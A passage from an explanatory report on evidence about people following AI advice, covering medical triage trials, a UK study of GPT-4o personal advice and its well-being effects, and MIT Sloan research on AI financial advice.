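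None of these trials used a 2026 model to repeat Bean and colleagues' test, in which members of the public decide how urgently to seek care. Current models may well do better on that test. But the newer evidence suggests that people, including those with medical training, still leave much of a good model's advice unused.

### Personal and financial advice

People seem more willing to follow advice about their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. Even when the advice was about something consequential or hard to reverse, more than 60% said they had followed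 it.

People who received the advice felt no better in the long run than people who had chatted about hobbies, and their well-being was slightly worse for a short time after the conversation. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and these users later reported higher well-being than those who had received less personal advice.

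The advice may still have been good. One 20-minute conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being, and good career advice can take years to help. The figures for following advice are self-reported and may include very small steps, since 59.5% of the people who talked about hobbies also said they had followed advice.

The quality of AI financial advice depends on how the question is worded. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research which found that following AI advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending that standard economic models recommend. MIT Sloan reports elsewhere that the language models gave better advice when the prompt spelled out assumptions about retirement age, job security and taxes, but ordinary users rarely write such prompts. The language models also told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending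 too sharply, even those with savings. These calculations assume that people follow the advice exactly, and the pension experiment suggests that most would follow it only partly.
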